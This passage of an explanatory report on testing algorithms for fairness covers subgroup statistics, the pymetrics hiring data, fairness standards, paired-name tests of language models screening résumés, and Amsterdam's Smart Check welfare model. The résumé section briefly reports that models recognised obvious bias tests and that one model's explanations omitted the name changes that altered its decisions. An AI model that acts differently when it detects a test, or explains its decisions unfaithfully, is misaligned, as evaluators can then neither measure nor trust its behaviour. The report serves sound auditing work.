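| Women | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Both sexes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

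Comparing by sex alone or by group alone shows no gap, but women in group A and men in group B have an impact ratio of 0.67. In the COMPAS data, Tang and colleagues found the largest shortfall in precision among white women under 25, a subgroup that comparing by race, sex or age alone would not identify.

Combinations are hard to test because they multiply quickly. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and three age bands make 30 combinations, and the smallest may contain only a handful of people. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how extreme a small group's results must be before a reviewer can distinguish them from chance. If a classifier rejects half of everyone, it must reject at least nine people in a group of ten. If it rejects 90% of everyone, the group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, which would happen by chance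 about 2.5% of the time (0.9³⁵). In a smaller group, even rejecting every member would not be statistically significant, however unfair the classifier was.

Some measures give small groups less weight, for example by multiplying each group's gap by its share of the population. A 30-point gap for 1% of the population then counts as 0.3, while a one-point gap for half the population counts as 0.5. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) objects that such measures "lower the fairness bar" for small groups. Uncertainty about a group's results is a reason to draw conclusions cautiously, but it doesn't make unfair treatment of the group's members more acceptable.

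### False alarms from many comparisons

Each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. If a reviewer makes 20 independent comparisons for a perfectly fair product, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, a result counts only if chance would produce it less than 0.25% of the time. This makes real gaps harder to find, so the sample needed to detect true positive rates of 80% against 75% rises from about 1,090 qualified people per group to about 2,080.

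The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It allows some false alarms but aims to keep them to an average of 5% of the groups the reviewer flags. The reviewer first calculates each comparison's p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if the underlying rates are equal, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With ten comparisons, the limit is 0.005 for the smallest, 0.010 for the second smallest, 0.015 for the third, and so on. The reviewer finds the last p-value that is within its limit, and flags that group and every group before it.

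Suppose the five smallest of the ten p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.030 and 0.040. All five would count as significant without a correction. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the first three, because 0.012 is under its limit of 0.015 but 0.030 and 0.040 are over theirs. Bonferroni keeps only the first.

Tang and colleagues simulated audits of 26 groups with about 38 people in each. When every group's gap was exactly at the tolerance, their test for proving violations, with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, wrongly flagged at least one group in 5% of audits. Their most sensitive screening test did so in 90% of audits, and it flagged at least one group in 30% of audits even when no group had any gap. But it also found more of the real violations. In one simulation where every group exceeded the tolerance, it detected 46% of the violations, compared with 12% for the stricter test. A team that uses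 such a screen needs to check each flagged group with new data before drawing conclusions.

If a product must pass an equivalence test for every group, adding groups makes a fair product more likely to fail without making an unfair one more likely to pass. With 20 independent comparisons and an 80% chance of passing each, a fair product would pass them all only about 1% of the time.

Reporting the difference between the best and worst group can also mislead. Suppose a classifier has a true positive rate of 80% in each of 20 groups, and the reviewer tests 50 qualified people from each. The highest and lowest measured rates will differ by about 21 percentage points on average, purely by chance. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that many common measures of disparity across groups exaggerate it in this way, and proposes a corrected estimate of how much performance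 varies between groups. On one real dataset, the uncorrected measures indicated significant differences that disappeared after the correction.

### Getting more from small groups

The formulas for the two-proportion test are unreliable when the counts are very small. Ferrara and colleagues use a standard formula only if at least 30 people were selected and 30 rejected, both inside the group and outside it. Otherwise, they use a Bayesian method, which starts by treating every possible set of rates as equally likely and then updates these probabilities using the results. A computer draws thousands of pairs of selection rates from the updated probabilities, and the middle 95% of the gaps between them form the interval. If a screen selects five of ten people from one group and three of ten from another, this interval runs from roughly −20 to 50 percentage points.

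Ferrara and colleagues compared their test with a fixed threshold of ten points, using classifiers trained on 20 random divisions of the COMPAS data. For one small group, the threshold flagged a violation in about half of the divisions, while their test never did. In census data on income, the threshold missed a significant gap in a large group. However, their test checks only whether a gap exists, so it will flag even trivial gaps once groups are large enough and will rarely flag serious ones in small groups. Comparing the Bayesian interval with a tolerance would avoid flagging trivial gaps and would show when there is too little information to judge a small group.

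The choice of test also affects whether a gap is detected. *FairTree* (2026) presents a method of searching for subgroups in which a model performs worse. In simulations with 500 people, one version detected gaps reliably even when the smaller group made up 20% of the sample, while another detected few gaps regardless of group size.

The reviewer may need to sample small groups more heavily, because statistical methods can't make up for having too few people. If women over 50 from a certain ethnic group make up 2% of applicants, a random sample of 10,000 will include only about 200 of them. When labels are expensive, the reviewer can check the label of every applicant from that group and only a fraction of the others. Sampling this way doesn't distort the comparison between groups, because the reviewer calculates each group's rates separately, but any overall average needs reweighting.

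Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, propose a method for choosing individual cases to test. The auditor has a pool of people's data but must query the classifier to see each decision. After each query, the auditor picks the next case that would reveal the most about the differences between groups. The method estimates the largest gap in selection rates and describes the kinds of cases where it arises. This takes fewer queries, which helps if the classifier's owner limits them, but it does not show who was qualified. The chosen cases are also not a random sample, so an auditor cannot apply the two-proportion test directly to them.

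### Four million applications to jobs screened by pymetrics

Gaps can also disappear when a reviewer combines results from different jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found this in the records of pymetrics, whose software screened applicants for many large employers. The data cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

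Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. For each client, the company trained a classifier to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in its database. The company recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, and employers typically rejected the rest. The games contained no names, schools or hobbies from which a classifier could infer race.

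The company also tried to remove bias from each model before using it. In a study the company funded, outside researchers had examined seven models and confirmed that the training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact. The company's own earlier analysis of selection rates, which combined all positions, had found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines.

Bommasani and colleagues obtained the same result from the combined data. The software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. They then tested each position separately, as the guidelines expect an employer to do. They counted a position as having an adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96. They left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported their race, and applied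 the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to account for testing so many positions.

| Applicants | Combined selection rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The 82 positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. If Black applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone through. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants is 29,320. Separating the positions revealed gaps that the combined figures had hidden, because positions with small gaps offset those with large ones. At Berkeley, by contrast, most of the gap against women disappeared when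 the departments were separated.

Whether to use 17.6% or 10.6% depends on the question. Someone estimating how common adverse impact is across hundreds of positions should use the corrected figure, 10.6%, since some of the 136 are probably due to chance. An employer checking one job has made only one comparison for each group, so it has no reason to correct for the other 771. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected results may matter just as much for enforcement, because a regulator can choose which employers to investigate.

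The method compares each group with whichever group had the highest rate, which is likely to be high partly by luck, so it tends to overstate gaps. But this bias can't explain most of the result for Black applicants, because the same method flagged only 0.8% of positions for Hispanic applicants, who were about as numerous in the data.

It also misses real gaps at positions with few applicants. If 58 of 100 white applicants and 12 of 30 Black applicants are recommended for a position, the ratio of the recommendation rates is 0.69, but z is only 1.7, so the position does not count.

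Comparisons by sex alone showed adverse impact on women at 1.8% of positions and on men at 0.1%. Comparisons by race and sex together showed adverse impact on Black women at 8.5% of positions, which received 44% of Black women's applications. The method may account for part of the higher figure, because these comparisons use the highest rate among all combinations of race and sex as the benchmark.

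Race is missing for 60% of applicants, which is the largest gap in the data. Employers could stop the company from collecting it, and applicants could decline to give it. Bommasani and colleagues did not guess the missing answers. They expect the true number of affected people to be higher than they measured, because many applicants and positions were left out of the tests. That is reasonable for the total, but the share of positions with adverse impact could be higher or lower than 10.6% if the people who reported their race differed from those who did not.

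Averages also hid repeated rejections of the same people. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, more than would be expected if each decision were independent. The company reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so one poor performance could affect applications to several employers. In an earlier experiment, other researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms and found that repeated rejections were about as common as would be expected from independent decisions. Bommasani and colleagues also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, and every applicant received a recommendation from at least 11% of them. The repeated rejections therefore depended partly on where people applied.

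The study has no data on how well applicants would have done the job, so it can compare selection rates but cannot show whether the software rejected qualified people from one group more often than from another. It also doesn't show whether another model could have served the employers equally well with less adverse impact, which matters in a US discrimination case. Employers used the recommendations in different ways, some of them with more than two categories, and the researchers could not see whom they finally hired. Software that reads résumés might produce different results from software that scores games.

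Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors report results for each position, but New York City's published example audit appears to merge records from several employers into one calculation. An employer relying on such an audit could miss an impact ratio well below 0.8 for its own job.

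## How a review runs, from requirement to release decision

Someone has to decide how strict a fairness test the product needs before calculating any intervals. The *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2023), from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research body, gives a detailed procedure for this. It treats fairness as one of five product qualities, along with safety, performance, privacy and security. The guideline is voluntary.

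The third edition of AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline*, described here, is the latest in English. The fourth and newest edition came out in Japanese in December 2023, but the guideline's web page still lists the English translation as "to be published".

### Three levels of fairness

AIST gives each product one of three fairness levels. If a product meets the conditions for more than one, the most demanding applies.

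| Level | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (mandatory) | Laws or equivalent social guidelines require fair treatment, or the product uses personal data and directly affects people's rights | Everything at level 1, plus: map how the attributes in the data influence each other, try several ways of correcting a gap, and consider measures outside the model if a gap remains |
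| 1 (best effort) | The developer can define what an unbiased product would be, or people may demand an explanation of how it treats them fairly | Record the requirement, set targets for the training data and the output, measure both, try at least one correction if the product misses a target, and record any remaining gap |
| 0 | Nobody can identify a fairness requirement, or people would accept unfair results for the sake of other benefits, such as performance | Choose fairness measures and record the results |

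A hiring screen is at level 2 on both grounds. AIST's example of level 0 is software that looks for mechanical defects. If it finds one kind of defect more often than others, nobody benefits from making it miss more of that kind.

Developers first set the level for the whole system, and the machine-learning part normally inherits it. That part can be one level lower if ordinary software monitors and corrects its output and the developer can verify that software by conventional methods. The exception does not mention people, so a recruiter who reviews the results would not lower the level.

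AIST offers no standard route to level 2 for developers who can only adjust a finished model. It advises them to work out in advance which adjustments they can make, and to reconsider the project's scope if these are unlikely to be enough. An employer that builds a screening tool on a commercial language model is often in this position, because it can change the instructions and the threshold but not the training.

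### From a principle to a number

Fairness requirements usually start as general statements, such as "treat applicants equally". AIST recommends analysing them as safety engineers analyse hazards, by asking how the product could fail to treat people equally and what harm would follow. The developer then decides whether the requirement concerns equal treatment or equal outcomes, and chooses a numerical measure after studying the data. For the hiring screen, the steps might be:

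1. Requirement: qualified applicants should have the same chance of an interview whatever their group.
2. Risk: the screen rejects a larger share of qualified applicants from group B.
3. Measure: the gap in true positive rates.
4. Target: a gap of no more than five percentage points.

AIST uses university admissions to illustrate the difficulty of the early steps. The same data would lead to different measures depending on how the university regards its entrance exam. If it regards the answers as the proper basis for admission, fairness means giving the same marks for the same answers. It could instead regard the exam as an imperfect sign of an applicant's potential to graduate, and might then correct for poor schooling that may have lowered some applicants' scores.

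At level 2, the developer also draws a diagram of what influences what. In the admissions example, one arrow runs from sex to choice of department and another from department to admission. Whether this path is fair depends on facts outside the data, such as whether social pressure steers women towards certain departments or whether the university deliberately admits fewer people to departments that women prefer.

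Before training begins, the developer should also settle which corrections are acceptable and how to decide whether to stop development if none works. This is useful because a company that has already paid for a product has a strong incentive to find reasons to release it.

The guideline lists demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity as possible measures, but does not set a maximum gap for any of them. Even at level 2, developers only have to improve the results "as much as possible". One company could therefore follow the guideline with a tolerance of two percentage points and another with a tolerance of fifteen.

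### International and European standards

The main international documents on bias are also mostly about process. ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) is a technical report. Its 2024 technical specification covers treating unwanted bias in classifiers and in models that predict quantities, and the European standards bodies adopted it as CEN-CENELEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024). Such documents rank below full standards, as *Standardised bias?* points out.

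The engineering association IEEE (2024) has a full standard on algorithmic bias, IEEE 7003-2024, which is free to read. It covers how to choose data for checking bias, how to state the limits within which a developer has validated an algorithm, and how to keep users from misinterpreting its output. Horizon's *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!* reports that the standard took seven years to develop and came out in January 2025.

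The European standards bodies are also writing a standard on bias, prEN 18283, to support the AI Act. Germany's standards body, DIN, lists the draft as *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), dated November 2026. A related standard on quality management is further along. The formal vote on it closed in June, according to CEN's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

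To speed up this work, CEN and CENELEC decided that a standard can skip the formal vote if the public consultation on the draft goes well. In that case, they hold comments from the consultation for the standard's next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025).

The draft on bias includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". This gives the companies that make and use a product considerable influence over what counts as a problem. Applicants and benefit claimants don't help write the specification, so an outside reviewer should question it as well as test the product against it.

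### The order of a review

A review that follows these principles has six steps:

1. Name the decision that the product makes or influences, and the people whom its mistakes can harm.
2. Fix the groups, the criterion, the tolerance and the sample size in writing before seeing any results.
3. Test the whole product at the threshold it will really use, including what people do with its output.
4. Report the counts, rates and confidence intervals for every group, including groups too small to judge.
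5. Decide whether to release, restrict, repair or withdraw the product.
6. Record the decision, the reasons for it and who made it.

The company whose product is being tested should not choose the test sample, because it could pick cases that the product handles well or was trained on. AIST likewise tells developers never to train a model on the test data that a client supplies.

Testing the whole product can reveal a gap that testing the software alone misses. The hiring screen's true positive rate is 80% in both groups. Suppose recruiters then read the applications it selects and decide whom to interview. They turn down 20 of the 400 qualified people selected from group A and 48 of the 240 from group B, so 76% of qualified applicants in group A get an interview, compared with 64% in group B. The recruiters may have noticed that the people selected from group B are less often qualified,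 and become more sceptical of all of them.

A short report on this product might look like this:

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which applicants get an interview |
| Main harm | Qualified applicants lose interviews |
| Groups | A and B |
| Criterion and tolerance | True positive rates within five percentage points, using a 95% interval |
| Planned sample | 1,350 qualified applicants per group |
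| Actual sample | 500 qualified of 1,000 applicants in A; 300 of 1,000 in B |
| Screen alone | Selects 400 of 500 (80%) and 240 of 300 (80%); gap 0 points (−5.7 to 5.7); insufficient information |
| Screen and recruiters | Interview 380 of 500 (76%) and 192 of 300 (64%); gap 12 points (5.4 to 18.6); fail |
| Further check | All interviews: 450 of 1,000 and 280 of 1,000; impact ratio 0.62 |
| Decision | Repair: interview everyone the screen selects, then test again on the planned sample |
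| Reason | The recruiters' decisions account for the whole measured gap in true positive rates |

The repair would bring the measured rates back to 80% in both groups, but the product could not pass until the employer had tested the planned sample, which would take about 4,500 applicants from group B.

A reviewer should release a product only if it meets the tolerance for every group that the plan names. If the product passes in some uses but not in others, it makes sense to restrict it to the uses where it passed. For example, an employer could use a screen for warehouse jobs, where it has passed, but not for office jobs, which have had too few applicants for a test. If the product fails and nobody can repair it, the employer should withdraw it unless the alternative is worse for the people the product harms, such as when recruiters working without the screen produce a larger gap.

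The record should let someone who disagrees with the decision find the part they dispute. A later reviewer may accept the figures in the sample report but think five points is too generous, or doubt the ratings that determined who was qualified.

### Paired-input tests

A paired-input test runs a classifier on two inputs that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as an applicant's name, and compares the outputs. Economists first used the method on human employers. In an experiment described in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

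Paired-input tests check for unequal treatment, while group criteria measure differences in results. A paired test needs no labels and no record of real applicants' race or sex, and a reviewer can create as many pairs as the budget allows. If the output consistently changes when only the name changes, the name is the cause.

But a classifier can pass a paired test and still disadvantage a group. If the hiring screen uses only years of experience and a test mark, changing the name will never change its decision, even though its impact ratio is 0.76. The screen would also pass if the test mark predicted performance well in group A and hardly at all in group B. Changing the name also doesn't test the effect of other clues to a person's group. *Beyond the Name* (2026) finds that résumés without names can still reveal people's ethnic and cultural background.

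Group criteria can miss unequal treatment too. Suppose a screen would select 50% of group A and 60% of group B on qualifications alone, but it rejects one in six of the qualified group B applicants because of their names. It then selects 50% of each group, so it meets demographic parity. A paired test would detect the penalty, because the rejected applicants would be selected under a different name.

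The two-proportion test does not suit paired data, because the two versions of a résumé are not independent. Reviewers can use McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs where the decisions differ. Gao and colleagues showed OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo 24,024 pairs of profiles. In 953 pairs it accepted only the applicant with the White name, and in 443 only the one with the Black name:

gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

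χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 186

If names made no difference, χ² would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so chance can't explain this gap.

The average gap can also be much smaller than the share of decisions that change. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gave different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%). It favoured the Black name in about 2,180 pairs and the White name in about 1,460, so the gap was 3.01 points. A reviewer should report both the gap and the share of changed decisions, because a screen that often changes its decision when only the name changes is unreliable even if neither group loses overall.

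### Language models that screen résumés

Many recent paired tests concern large language models, which employers can use to screen résumés without training their own classifier. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, examined whether telling a model not to discriminate is enough to prevent bias. They varied the names on 111 information technology résumés to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and asked several models whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias.

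With a simple prompt, the gaps were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the racial gap in interview rates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B and reached 6 to 9 points for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whenever such details produced a gap, it favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

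Prompting these commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, yet its explanations never mentioned race or sex. Reviewers therefore can't rely on a model's explanations in place of comparing its decisions.

Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps more reliably by changing the models' internal activity. They compared a model's activity on text about different groups to find one direction that corresponds to race and another that corresponds to sex. They then moved the activity to the midpoint along each direction while the model read a résumé. This usually reduced the gaps to under one percentage point, and always to under 2.5. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method requires access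 to the model's internal activity, which customers of commercial models usually don't have.

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026, using about 6,000 real job advertisements and identical profiles under different names. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White applicants by 2.12 points and men by 1.92. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White applicants or men, and nine significantly favoured Black applicants, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. The largest gap in favour of women was 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suspect that changes in how companies train models to behave explain the reversal, but one model from 2023 is weak evidence of a trend.

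Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found even less bias in five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, asking the models to rate applications, accept or reject them, or rank four at a time. None of their 36 planned comparisons between White people and other groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Shortlisting rates for Black and White applicants differed by 0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.2 in the direction they measured.

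Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average, which was at least comparable to any effect of race. An employer that always lists candidates alphabetically could therefore favour some ethnic groups over others, so a reviewer should vary the order.

The models also seemed to recognise obvious tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed them the same application under four names, the models always ranked all four equally and, when asked later, usually described the request as a test of fairness or bias. The models did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties may reflect identical content. Either way, such a test could not show a preference, so Vohra and Ravikiran also mixed applications of different quality and balanced the names across them. The models rarely described these requests as tests.

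They also added artificial gaps to the triage rankings to check whether their method could detect them. It measured an added gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, but could not reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less. Any reviewer can use this check, and it is especially valuable when a test finds no gap.

These studies conflict less than they appear to. Gao and colleagues used many more applications per model, so they could detect smaller differences. Their prompts named the company and its location but did not describe its culture, and Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, so neither study tested the fuller descriptions that Karvonen and Marks used. But Karvonen and Marks tested older models, so their figures may not apply to current ones. A reviewer can't settle the matter by citing these studies and has to test the model with the prompt and hiring instructions that the employer will use.

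The results can also depend on the job and on which output the reviewer examines. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested 80 versions of each résumé with male and female Indian names and found no overall effect on scores, but noted possible differences for particular combinations of model and job. Keita and colleagues found that models estimated higher salaries for men, but when the same models recommended jobs, the lists for men leaned only slightly more towards management. A reviewer who checked only the job lists would have seen little of the gap in salary estimates.

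### Looking for a less discriminatory model

When a product fails, the reviewer can ask whether another version would do the same job with a smaller gap. Developers can often train many models that are about equally accurate but make different decisions about individuals, which researchers call model multiplicity. This happens partly because training involves random choices, such as the order of the training data.

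For example, another version of the hiring screen might give these results, with 1,000 applicants in each group as before:

| Measure | Original, A | Original, B | Alternative, A | Alternative, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people selected | 400 | 240 | 390 | 255 |
| Unqualified people selected | 100 | 140 | 90 | 155 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 38% | 48% | 41% |
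| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 78% | 85% |

The alternative is as accurate as the original, and its impact ratio is 0.85 instead of 0.76. But it has a seven-point gap in true positive rates, where the original had none. The reviewer therefore needs to choose the criterion before asking for alternatives, and check that the new model hasn't created another serious gap.

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that, with some effort, a developer can "almost certainly" find an equally accurate model with less disparate impact than the original. The existence of such a model could decide the last step of a US disparate-impact case. Developers are better placed than rejected applicants to search for one because they have the data and the training software. A US employer should still take legal advice first, given the Office of Legal Counsel's objection to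 changes meant to alter the racial balance.

In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) measured how much retraining can narrow the gap in selection rates between groups. They used public data on credit, employment and mortgages and three common types of model, training 5,000 models at a time on samples of 3,000 people. The gap often varied by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%, so choosing the model with the smallest gap usually reduced accuracy only slightly.

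Most of the benefit came early, and after about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent on average. Gains shrink because, if the same procedure produces every model independently, the 61st has only a 1 in 61 chance of having the smallest gap. If the smallest gap so far is four percentage points, a new model can reduce it by at most four, so the expected improvement is at most about 4 / 61 ≈ 0.07 points.

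Hays and colleagues turn this reasoning into a rule for when to stop. The developer decides how much a reduction in the gap is worth and what it costs to train another model, and stops when

expected reduction in the gap ≤ cost of one more model / value of reducing the gap by one unit

Their method calculates an upper limit on the expected reduction at a chosen confidence level, such as 95%. This answers the objection that a search could go on forever, and gives the developer evidence to show a court or regulator. But the limit covers only retraining on the same data and inputs, so collecting better data or changing the inputs might still reduce the gap.

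Training about four million models in these experiments also cost only an estimated $165. Commercial lenders often have far more data, which makes training more expensive and would probably make the models more alike, so Hays and colleagues caution that the gains may be smaller in industry.

A more serious risk is that the improvement disappears when the model is used on new people. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows this with an extreme case. As long as no two applicants are identical, a rule can memorise the correct classification for everyone in one set and select everyone in a second. The rule looks perfectly accurate on the first set and perfectly fair on the second, where there is no gap between groups, but it is useless for anyone else.

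Ordinary searches have a milder version of the problem. Suppose a developer trains 60 models that all have a true gap of eight percentage points, and measures each gap with a standard error of two points. If the errors were independent, the smallest measured gap would be about 3.4 points on average. The developer would choose that model and report that the gap had more than halved, although nothing had improved. Testing all the models on the same people makes the errors more alike, which reduces the false improvement but does not remove it.

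The remedy is to divide the data into three parts. The developer trains the models on the first part and uses the second to choose among them, and the reviewer keeps the third for a single test of the chosen model. Laufer and colleagues found that retraining sometimes reduced the gap on new data, in some cases without making the model less useful. In a lawsuit, both sides may already have seen all the data, so Laufer and colleagues suggest that courts also consider whether a proposed alternative is reasonable. An alternative much more complicated than the original is less likely to be reasonable, since complicated models are more likely to have memorised the data.

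## Testing again after release

The result of a fairness test applies only to the product, use and group of people tested. Any of these can change after release, so a product that passed can later fail. This happened in Amsterdam in 2023 with Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. The city corrected a bias before launching the model, then found the opposite bias when it used the model on live applications.

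### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city began designing Smart Check in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases.

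The model had 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. It did not use sex, nationality or age, and the designers tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. According to the city's register entry, *Researchworthiness*, if an application scored above 0.56, an enforcement worker checked whether it deserved an investigation.

The labels came from about 3,400 past investigations. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, notes that the city admitted its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. The cases were also unrepresentative, because caseworkers had chosen them for looking suspicious. More than half of the applications were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of benefit recipients.

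The city's fairness criterion was an equal false positive share, which is easy to confuse with an equal false positive rate:

false positive share = people wrongly flagged / everyone in the group

The false positive rate counts the same people but divides by only those with nothing to investigate.

The city reasoned that the burden of needless investigations should fall evenly across groups. It decided against comparing the share of each group's flags that were wrong, because it thought this reflected the model's efficiency more than harm to vulnerable groups.

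### What the first model's figures show

The city tried the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts investigated the flagged applications again, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

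Lighthouse Reports obtained the first model's results for applicants with and without Dutch citizenship. The table converts them to 1,000 people per group.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, worth investigating | 354 | 209 |
| Not flagged, worth investigating | 243 | 261 |
| Flagged, nothing to investigate | 177 | 137 |
| Not flagged, nothing to investigate | 226 | 393 |
| Selection rate | 53.0% | 34.6% |
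| False positive share | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch applicants, even among those with nothing to investigate. But a larger share of its flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, so a reviewer who looked only at that share would conclude that the model was biased against Dutch people.

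Lighthouse Reports writes that non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely to be wrongly selected. That is true of the false positive share, since 17.7 / 13.7 = 1.29. The false positive rate was 70% higher for non-Dutch applicants, because 43.9 / 25.9 = 1.70. The difference arises because

false positive share = (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

The base rates in the table are 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. A smaller proportion of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, so fewer could be wrongly flagged, which made the gap look smaller. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch share to 13.7%, it would have met its criterion exactly, but a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

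### Reweighting the training data

The city tried to correct the bias by reweighting, which makes some past cases count for more than others in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases it did the reverse.

Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the standard formula for the weights:

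weight = (share of cases from the group × share of cases with the label) / share of cases with both

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 people from each group, with 600 positive cases in the non-Western group and 470 in the Western group. Overall, 53.5% of cases are positive, so if nationality and label were unrelated, each group would have 535 positive cases. The weight for a positive case is therefore 535 / 600 = 0.89 in the non-Western group and 535 / 470 = 1.14 in the Western group. For negative cases, the weights are 1.16 and 0.88 respectively. Both groups then have a weighted base rate of 53.5%, so the weighted training data contain no overall link between nationality and the label.

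Reweighting pushes a model towards equal selection rates, even if the developer wants to equalise errors. Ionescu and colleagues tested the method on simulated patients with accurate labels. When a minority group had the higher base rate, reweighting added six percentage points to the share of its cases that the model missed. About three-quarters of the apparent improvement in fairness came from this increase, and overall accuracy hardly changed. In welfare checks, an applicant whose case is missed avoids an investigation, so the same shift would favour the group with the higher base rate. If caseworkers had labelled too many non-Western applicants as worth investigating, reweighting might also have corrected part of that error.

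In Amsterdam's tests, reweighting almost removed the gap in false positive shares between Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in how often flags were wrong grew substantially. The first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and the reweighted model put them at a greater disadvantage. The city's bias analysis did not check for this because it did not look at whether applicants had children.

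Lighthouse Reports concludes that reducing one gap will "always" increase another. This goes further than the impossibility theorem, which rules out full equality on every measure when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect. Suppose a better model wrongly flagged 150 non-Dutch applicants instead of 177, and correctly flagged 260 Dutch applicants instead of 209, with no other changes:

| Gap between the groups | First model | Better model |
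|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 18.5 points | 10.7 points |
| False positive share | 4.0 points | 1.3 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 11.4 points |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 6.3 points | 4.7 points |

Every gap shrinks. The trade-off that Lighthouse Reports found was a real result of this reweighting, but the mathematics did not make it inevitable.

### The live pilot

Smart Check processed nearly 1,600 applications in a 2023 pilot, which ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports and from April to July according to the city's register. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was about as good as caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

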